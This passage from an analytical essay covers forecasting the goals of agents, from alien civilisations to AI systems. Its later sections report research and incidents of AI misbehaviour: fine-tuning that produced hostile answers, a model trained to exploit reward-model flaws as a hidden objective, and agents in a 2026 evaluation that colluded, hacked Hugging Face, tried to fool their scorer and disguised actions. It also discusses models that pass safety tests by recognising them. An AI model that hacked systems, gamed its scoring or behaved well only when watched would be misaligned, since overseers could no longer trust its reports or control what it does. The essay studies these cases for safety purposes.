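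Tarsney thinks we can predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. For example, suppose an agent values the best possible outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, and its present situation is equally likely to have any value in between. Trying to take control will lead to the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails, so the agent should try whenever its chance of success is higher than the value of its present situation. With a 95% chance of success, 95% of such agents would try, but with a 1% chance only 1% would.

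The philosopher David Thorstad had already questioned, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, whether results like those of Turner and colleagues show much about the danger from AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity because of instrumental convergence needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument and says he is unsure how much weight to give the rest.

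### Minsky on how aliens would think

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that intelligent aliens would think like us because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He expected them to have ideas of objects, which help manage space and materials, and of goals, which help manage time. They would also need to remember what had worked before, plan ahead, and break hard problems into easier ones.

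Minsky thought that some ideas have no simple alternatives, so almost any mind that develops by trying simple ideas first will find them. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this by examining the simplest programs for a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols according to a set of rules. Most of the first few thousand programs stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all performed a simple form of counting, in which they repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one.

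It is also hard to make a small change to arithmetic. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have corrected all the other sums, we have only renamed the old numbers.

This is a good reason to expect aliens to count. Minsky only suspected that the same was true of objects, causes and goals, and he called his arguments "very weak". His experiment also used only one way of writing programs, and different programs might be simplest in another. He accepted that aliens might have developed so far beyond caring about survival and controlling the physical world that we couldn't understand what mattered to them.

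Even if aliens think like us, we can't predict what they will do from that alone, because a hermit and a conqueror can reason in the same way. To predict whether a civilisation will hide or expand, we also have to make assumptions about what it would gain and risk.

### Lane's hidden watchers

Lane says we can know nothing about an alien civilisation's final goals, but he expects it to want to survive and acquire resources. He also assumes that it acts as a single agent towards outsiders, and that it is much older and more advanced than ours. He then argues as follows:

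1. An advanced civilisation could make any physical object at home more cheaply than it could fetch one from another star. Information about other planets' life, culture and technology is therefore the main resource worth seeking elsewhere.
2. Other civilisations might be dangerous. They are hard to understand, their technology can improve suddenly, and they could attack without warning.
3. A civilisation can deal with both concerns by sending probes that build copies of themselves from local materials. At 1% of the speed of light, they could spread from the centre of the galaxy to its edge in about five million years.
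4. The probes would hide. If people knew about them, they might interfere, copy the technology or alert a more powerful enemy. Human culture might also change in response, which would make it less useful as a source of new information.

Lane borrows much of the second step from the "dark forest" hypothesis of the novelist Liu Cixin, in which every civilisation is a silent hunter that destroys any other it finds. Lane thinks hunters who cared only about survival would have destroyed life on Earth long ago. His watchers wait because an inhabited planet keeps producing new information, and they act only when the danger outweighs the value of that information.

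He doesn't expect them to colonise the galaxy visibly. An enemy that found one colony could probably find the rest, and distant colonies might grow apart and become rivals.

Lane predicts that astronomers are unlikely to find evidence of alien civilisations. They have found none so far, but this hardly supports his theory, because we would expect the same if there were no aliens. He also thinks that some unexplained reports of objects in the sky are evidence of alien activity on Earth.

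One of his arguments concerns a reported object that could only have been an alien craft or secret human technology. He starts with a 99% probability that it was human, and supposes that the chance that someone has revealed the technology rises steadily to 100% after 30 years. He calculates that if nobody has revealed it after 20 years, the probability of an alien craft has risen to 67%.

This is a mistake, because two-thirds of secret human technologies would have come to light by then. The continued silence therefore has a probability of one-third if the object was human and 1 if it was alien. The odds on human technology fall from 99:1 to 33:1, and the probability of an alien craft rises from 1% to only about 3%. Even that assumes the report was accurate and there was no other explanation.

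### Hanson's expanding civilisations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another such civilisation displaces them. No new grabby civilisation can begin inside the space they control.

The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. To reach our level, life may have had to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance that life on a planet has completed them all by time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should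 appear in the distant future.

Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless its evolution takes fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that grabby civilisations impose a deadline, because no new civilisation can appear once they have filled the universe.

The model has three parameters:

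- **The number of hard steps.** If a planet completes all of them in time, each takes about equally long on average, however difficult it was, and so does the time left at the end. Earth has about 5.4 billion years in which complex life could develop. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion of them, which suggests 5.4/0.4 − 1 = 12.5 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests 5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9. The researchers use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to 12 plausible. (The model needs a figure for large regions of space, which can differ from the figure for a single planet.)
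- **How often grabby civilisations begin.** The researchers assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and date are typical of where and when such civilisations begin. This fixes the rate to within roughly a factor of two.
- **How fast they expand.** The researchers infer this from the fact that we don't see any.

The speed matters because we can see a civilisation coming only if its light reaches us first. The table shows how long we could see a civilisation before it reached us if it began 100 million light years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

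| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Its light reaches us after | It reaches us after | We could see it coming for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million years | 1,000 million years | 900 million years |
| 50% | 100 million years | 200 million years | 100 million years |
| 90% | 100 million years | 111 million years | 11 million years |
| 99% | 100 million years | 101 million years | 1 million years |

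Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand very fast, because we don't see any. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see some of them as large patches in the sky. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they have already reached most of the places from which someone could have seen them, so nobody like us is there to look.

They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. There may also be quiet civilisations that never expand. But if grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, we should expect our galaxy to have ever had another quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them become grabby. We should expect one to be active in our galaxy now only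 if fewer than about one in 10 million do.

### Why one theory predicts hiding and the other expansion

Hanson and colleagues define grabby civilisations as ones that expand, rather than deriving expansion from an agent's goals, and then ask what we would see. But a desire for survival and resources is an obvious reason to expand, since more space contains more materials and a civilisation with many homes is harder to destroy. Lane starts from the same desires and predicts hiding, because he makes different assumptions about rivals, detection and the resources required.

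| | Lane | Hanson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is worth having elsewhere | Mainly information | Space, for whatever purpose |
| Rivals | Probably numerous, and some may be older and stronger | Rare, and usually far away |
| What happens when rivals meet | One may destroy the other without warning | Both stop expanding where they meet |
| Effect of being seen | It may lead to an attack | None |

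Suppose that expanding would make a civilisation's future 10% more valuable by its own standards, but would also risk its being seen and destroyed. Expanding is better than hiding only if the chance of destruction is below about 9%. Two civilisations with the same goals could therefore behave in opposite ways because they estimate this risk differently.

Lane's fear of being seen makes the most sense for a civilisation that occupies one planet or expands slowly. One that expands at nearly the speed of light gives its neighbours little warning, and an enemy couldn't easily destroy it once it had spread across thousands of galaxies. It would be vulnerable at the beginning, though, and Lane could reply that hidden watchers would destroy it then. But the watchers would have to be present almost everywhere such a civilisation might begin, because even one civilisation that escaped them could become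 grabby.

They also disagree about how many rivals there are. Lane thinks that, because life appeared so early on Earth, it probably starts easily, and he sees little evidence for hard steps. But in the hard-steps model, an early start doesn't show that the step was easy, because on the planets where life succeeds, a step that usually takes a trillion years takes no longer on average than one that usually takes 100 billion.

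Finding a civilisation that had been visible for millions of years would be strong evidence against Lane's theory, because it would show that a civilisation can be seen without a hidden hunter destroying it. A brief signal would be weaker evidence, because Lane allows that a young civilisation might transmit for a short time before it hides or another destroys it. Finding no probes in the Solar System would count against the theory only to the extent that the search could have detected one that was trying to hide.

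Finding another civilisation in our own galaxy that had never expanded would count against the model of Hanson and colleagues, unless hardly any civilisations become grabby. The model would also lose its main support if biologists found that there were only one or two hard steps and astronomers found that planets around long-lived stars were uninhabitable. Humans would then no longer seem early, so no deadline would be needed to explain when they appeared.

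The researchers used the empty sky to estimate the speed of expansion, so it doesn't confirm the model. They also consider that grabby civilisations might change the appearance of space too subtly for us to have noticed. In that case, the civilisations could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers should look for long circular arcs in the sky at their borders. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread in ways that are very hard to see. If so, the empty sky is strong evidence only against conspicuous expansion.

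## Forecasting and explaining the behaviour of AI systems

Researchers studying an AI system have far more evidence than someone who landed beside Yudkowsky's alien machine, who would have only the finished object to work from. They know which company made the system and can often read what the company wanted it to do. They can ask a thousand copies the same question, then change one word and ask again. If they have its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, they can also examine what happens inside it while it works.

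But nobody writes such a system's goals into it directly. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Its makers then train it by showing it good answers, or by rewarding answers and actions that score well. This strengthens whatever led to the rewarded behaviour, which may not be what the makers intended. A model that earns rewards for refusing dangerous requests might become averse to causing harm, eager to please whoever marks its answers, or wary of certain words. Any of these would earn the same rewards in training, so the makers face the same identification problem as someone watching the woman with the two bottles.

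### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described three ways to predict what a superintelligent AI would want:

1. From its design. If its makers can build it so that it reliably pursues a goal they chose, we can expect it to pursue that goal, and to do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is.
2. From inheritance. If its makers copied it from a human brain, it may keep that person's motives.
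3. From instrumental reasons. Some things are useful for almost any goal, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice this.

A prediction from design is only as reliable as the makers' control over what they build. When Bostrom discussed prediction from inheritance, he had in mind a detailed copy of one person's brain, and he warned that copying or later improvements could corrupt the person's values. A language model inherits from people much more loosely, by learning from what they have written. It may pick up human ways of acting, but human writing includes swindlers as well as nurses, so we can't tell from this alone which a model will resemble.

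Bostrom also warned that an AI could be less like us than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things such as food, injury and its young, but an AI needn't care about any of them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found a serious problem for predictions from design. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw.

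Researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on flawed code. The new model wrote bad code, as an engineer might have expected, but it also gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers then trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class. This copy gave hardly any alarming answers, so the code alone can't have been responsible.

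Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. Failing to expect a result they had been shown is a worse failure than not thinking of it. But the survey measured surprise, so we can't tell what probability they would have given the result.

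Once we know the result, it is easy to explain by inheritance. In human writing, someone who secretly puts flaws in another person's code usually means harm, while someone who supplies flawed code for a class is a teacher. A model that has learned this association might also take on the rest of the saboteur's character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for an explanation of this kind. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. If that were the whole explanation, the flawed code should have done similar damage when the user wanted it for a class. Both explanations can account for the result, but it surprised people who already knew about human writing and safety training.

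It is still hard to predict when emergent misalignment will occur. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an attempt to replicate the finding on 12 models with public weights. Only two became misaligned consistently, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, but if larger models are more susceptible, a company that tests its training on a small, cheap model could be falsely reassured.

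The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate changes with the training data, the model, who or what judges the answers, and how bad an answer has to be to count. Some strange answers may only show that the fine-tuning damaged the model's abilities. The paper compares eight models and 13 training datasets using one procedure, and reports that models with the same score on Betley's eight questions can misbehave in different ways.

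In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside models as the models read each test question, before any narrow training. From this activity, they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after the training. Such a forecast doesn't require a theory of what the model wants, but it does require earlier cases of the same kind of training to learn how the activity relates to the later answers.

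### Estimating rare behaviour from a small sample

Anyone who asks Betley's model a few dozen questions will notice that something is wrong. Other behaviour is so rare that a test will probably miss it. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every million answers on average, a test with 1,000 questions has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. After the model has given the public a million answers, the chance that at least one contained dangerous instructions is about 63%.

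Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from questions that the model answered safely. A model's answer to a question can vary, so each question has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability, even if the model refuses almost every time. The researchers can calculate the probability of a particular answer from the model's output probabilities, or ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour occurs.

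They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as they try more questions. If *p* is a question's elicitation probability, they give it a score:

s = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest questions, the typical highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of questions. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

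| Number of questions | Typical elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The first probability is 10⁻⁴ and the second is 10⁻², so the exponent has halved. The forecast assumes that the exponent will keep halving with every tenfold increase, giving probabilities of 10⁻¹ and then 10⁻⁰·⁵.

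Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with questions meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In a wider set of tests, which also used samples as small as 100, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a company may release a model based on them.

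The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the forecast and actual probabilities still differed by less than two percentage points on average.

The team also forecast choices that a company would not want an AI to make. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about whether to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where none of the instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one.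 A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may also act differently when doing real work.

All these forecasts assume that the public will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records, and their estimate is no use if someone later clears the forest upstream. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study changes in the kinds of questions asked. They also extrapolated from fewer questions to more, not from one model to its more capable successor.

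*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 309 questions in 25 wordings each. Its estimates from 30% of these 7,725 queries reliably forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. This was an easier test because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. It was easier still if different wordings of the same question ended up in both groups.

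### Measuring how hard a system pursues a goal

If the situation does change, it helps to know what the system is trying to do and how hard it's trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it like this:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

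R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R_c is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. The model would reach 18 cm if it measured as well as it could, but it reaches 17 cm, so its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

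To find R_c, the researchers tested each ability separately. They asked a model only to measure one block with a simulated ruler that gave slightly different readings each time, and recorded the model's errors. They then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully when building.

None of the eight models tested was fully goal-directed on every task. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure of goal-directedness captures something fairly stable about each model.

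The measure depends on three assumptions. The model has to understand how the parts of the job fit together, or poor planning will look like lack of effort. It also has to try hard on the small tasks, because otherwise it will appear less able, and so more goal-directed, than it is. Finally, the measure counts only the goal in the instructions, but a model that earlier training has taught to finish quickly may take few measurements because it is pursuing that other goal well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

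The tests used models available in spring 2025. Just over a year later, some AI agents worked for days on a single task and broke into another company's computers to get a better score, so a low result for one generation of models is a poor guide to the next.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for evidence of a goal in a model's actions and internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, move through simple mazes to a marked square. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but did equally well when they rotated a maze or swapped the start and finish. This suggests that it was responding to the goal's location rather than to incidental features of the layout.

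In some mazes the model had to fetch a key to open a door, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door, leaving a useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. The model had probably learned that keys tend to be useful in games, but an observer who saw only these mazes might conclude that its goal was to collect keys, because its behaviour in them fits both explanations.

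Looking inside a model can help to separate its goals from its beliefs. The researchers trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze showing the model and the goal. They could then check whether a wrong turn made sense on the model's own map, and found its moves were broadly consistent with it. No one could examine Khrushchev's beliefs this way. But a probe can find information the model never uses, so the map is good evidence of a belief only if changing it would change what the model does.

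In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard (2025) doubt that any of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. They give the example of a mouse heading for cheese in a maze. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a researcher has to pick one of these goals before calculating a score. They add that a mouse competing with another mouse has to guess what its rival will do, which depends on what the rival expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only shows how well a researcher's model of the agent fits.

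As with the chess player who might want to lose, a forecaster can ignore such differences until the situation changes, for example when somebody adds a nut to the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score can determine in advance which differences will matter, and this makes it hard to certify that a system has safe goals in general.

### Searching for an objective planted in training

A company can have people check whether a model has acquired a goal it shouldn't have. Samuel Marks and colleagues practised this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers, and reward models have flaws that a language model can exploit. Marks's team trained a language model to exploit the flaws described in its training data, even when this made its answers worse. For example, according to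 that data, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong.

The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had never been trained to exploit. This is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective, because separate habits would not have extended to new cases.

Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the data, examining the model's internal activity and questioning the model in unusual ways. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed.

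The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only one team in the restricted group, we can't separate the effect of access from that of the team's skill or luck. The search was also easier than a real one would be. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. There might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident. A more capable model might also notice that someone was auditing it.

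### Attributing motives after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, investigators had to explain an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well tens of thousands of agents could break into practice software. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Two people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

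The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and records of about 1,300 runs. The records included each agent's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. They used other AI agents to classify the reasons 100 of the attackers gave for joining, and each attacker could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
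| To learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| To see what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to understand the scoring for about 60 of the agents, and to find solutions or earlier records for about 30.

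The agents were interested in the scoring because they wrongly believed that a scorer would check their records and disqualify them. They had concluded this from a paper about the test. Many of them had impossible tasks, and they had soon found a forbidden way to work out the answers that would show they had succeeded. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, although OpenAI had set up no such check and they could have received full marks by handing in the answers.

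Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the test, and assumed the agents knew too, would have expected them to stop within hours. Kent's analysts made the same mistake when they assumed Khrushchev understood the Americans. The investigators avoided it because they could read what the agents believed.

These classifications of the agents' motives may be unreliable. The investigators say they did not have time to check them carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and it tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The 100 agents all joined during the busiest hour, so they may not be typical of the rest. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, although all the cases the investigators found were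 small trials.

Still, the agents don't seem to have expected the scorer to read their chains of thought, so they had little reason to disguise their motives there. Their interest in scoring also appears in their messages and searches. One leading agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the search turned up no connection with the test, though it may have used up its compute allowance. The figure of 97 could be wrong by a fair amount without changing the conclusion. Relying on the difference between the 25 agents with assigned work and the 21 who wanted to help would be much riskier.

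One of the investigators wrote a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested in a comment that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. This explanation fits most of the table, but it fits less well with the agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scoring. However, many of those agents already thought their own chances of success were close to zero, so they had little to lose.

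Bostrom's routes would have given mixed results here:

- The instructions made it clear which weakness each agent was allowed to use, and the agents understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A forecast based on what OpenAI wanted would have missed the attack, though it would have got a few details right. One agent, for example, stopped another from emailing the owner of some data because it considered this manipulative. (About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the attack says less about how well its public products match its intentions.)
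- The agents greeted one another with excitement, divided up the work, apologised for false alarms and pressed each other to keep promises. People do all these things, and a model could have learned them from human writing. But one researcher told the investigators that the agents had also been through training in which they had to collaborate, and this could explain the same behaviour.
- Two-thirds of the agents wanted equipment or passwords, as we would expect from instrumental reasons. Their willingness to end their own runs looks like an exception, but Bostrom had pointed out that software which is easy to copy may have little reason to preserve any one copy.

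Changing the situation could help distinguish between these explanations, as with the two bottles. The table gives some predictions for agents that had already found the forbidden answers.

| What an agent mainly wants | If it learns that nobody checks the records | If it has no contact with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| To pass its test | Hands in the answer and stops | Keeps looking for a way to cheat |
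| To help other agents | Tells the others before stopping | Has no reason to attack |
| To gain access to computers | Carries on | Carries on |

The investigators could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the attack. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. We know fairly well what most of these agents were trying to do that week, but until someone answers these questions, we will know much less about what their successors will do.

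### When a system recognises a test

Companies mostly predict how a new model will behave from how it behaves in tests. This is weaker evidence if the model can tell it's being tested. In a made-up example, a well-behaved model passes a safety test 99% of the time. A badly behaved model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but 99% of the time if it does, because it then behaves well on purpose.

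| How often the bad model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio for good behaviour after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 5 to 1 |
| Half the time | 60% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 90% of the time | 91% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Always | 99% | 1 to 1 |

Repeating the test doesn't help much if the model usually recognises it. Ten independent passes favour good behaviour by nearly nine million to one if the model never recognises the test, but by only about 2.3 to one if it does so 90% of the time. We should expect more capable models to be better at spotting tests, so the same perfect record may be weaker evidence of good behaviour in those models.

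For similar reasons, a model can pass without intending to deceive. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, as in the work of Betley's team, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers meant to repair it. Afterwards the model gave almost no bad answers to the usual questions. But when standing instructions about coding made the questions resemble the earlier training, it gave a substantial share of bad answers to two of the eight. Someone who knew the model's history would have known to try this, whereas an outsider with only the finished model would have had to guess.

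Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into real computers, and several remarked that they did not have permission to do so. They knew they were taking a test, and without one they would have had no scorer to fool. But people also check an agent's results in ordinary work, so an agent that cheats in a test might cheat there too.

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real requests. Jones and colleagues suggest taking these from records of past use, which would also make the test questions more like the ones the model will face. This works best for tasks that people already give to AI systems. When a more capable model arrives, people will give it work that no earlier model could do, and there will be no past requests to copy for that work.
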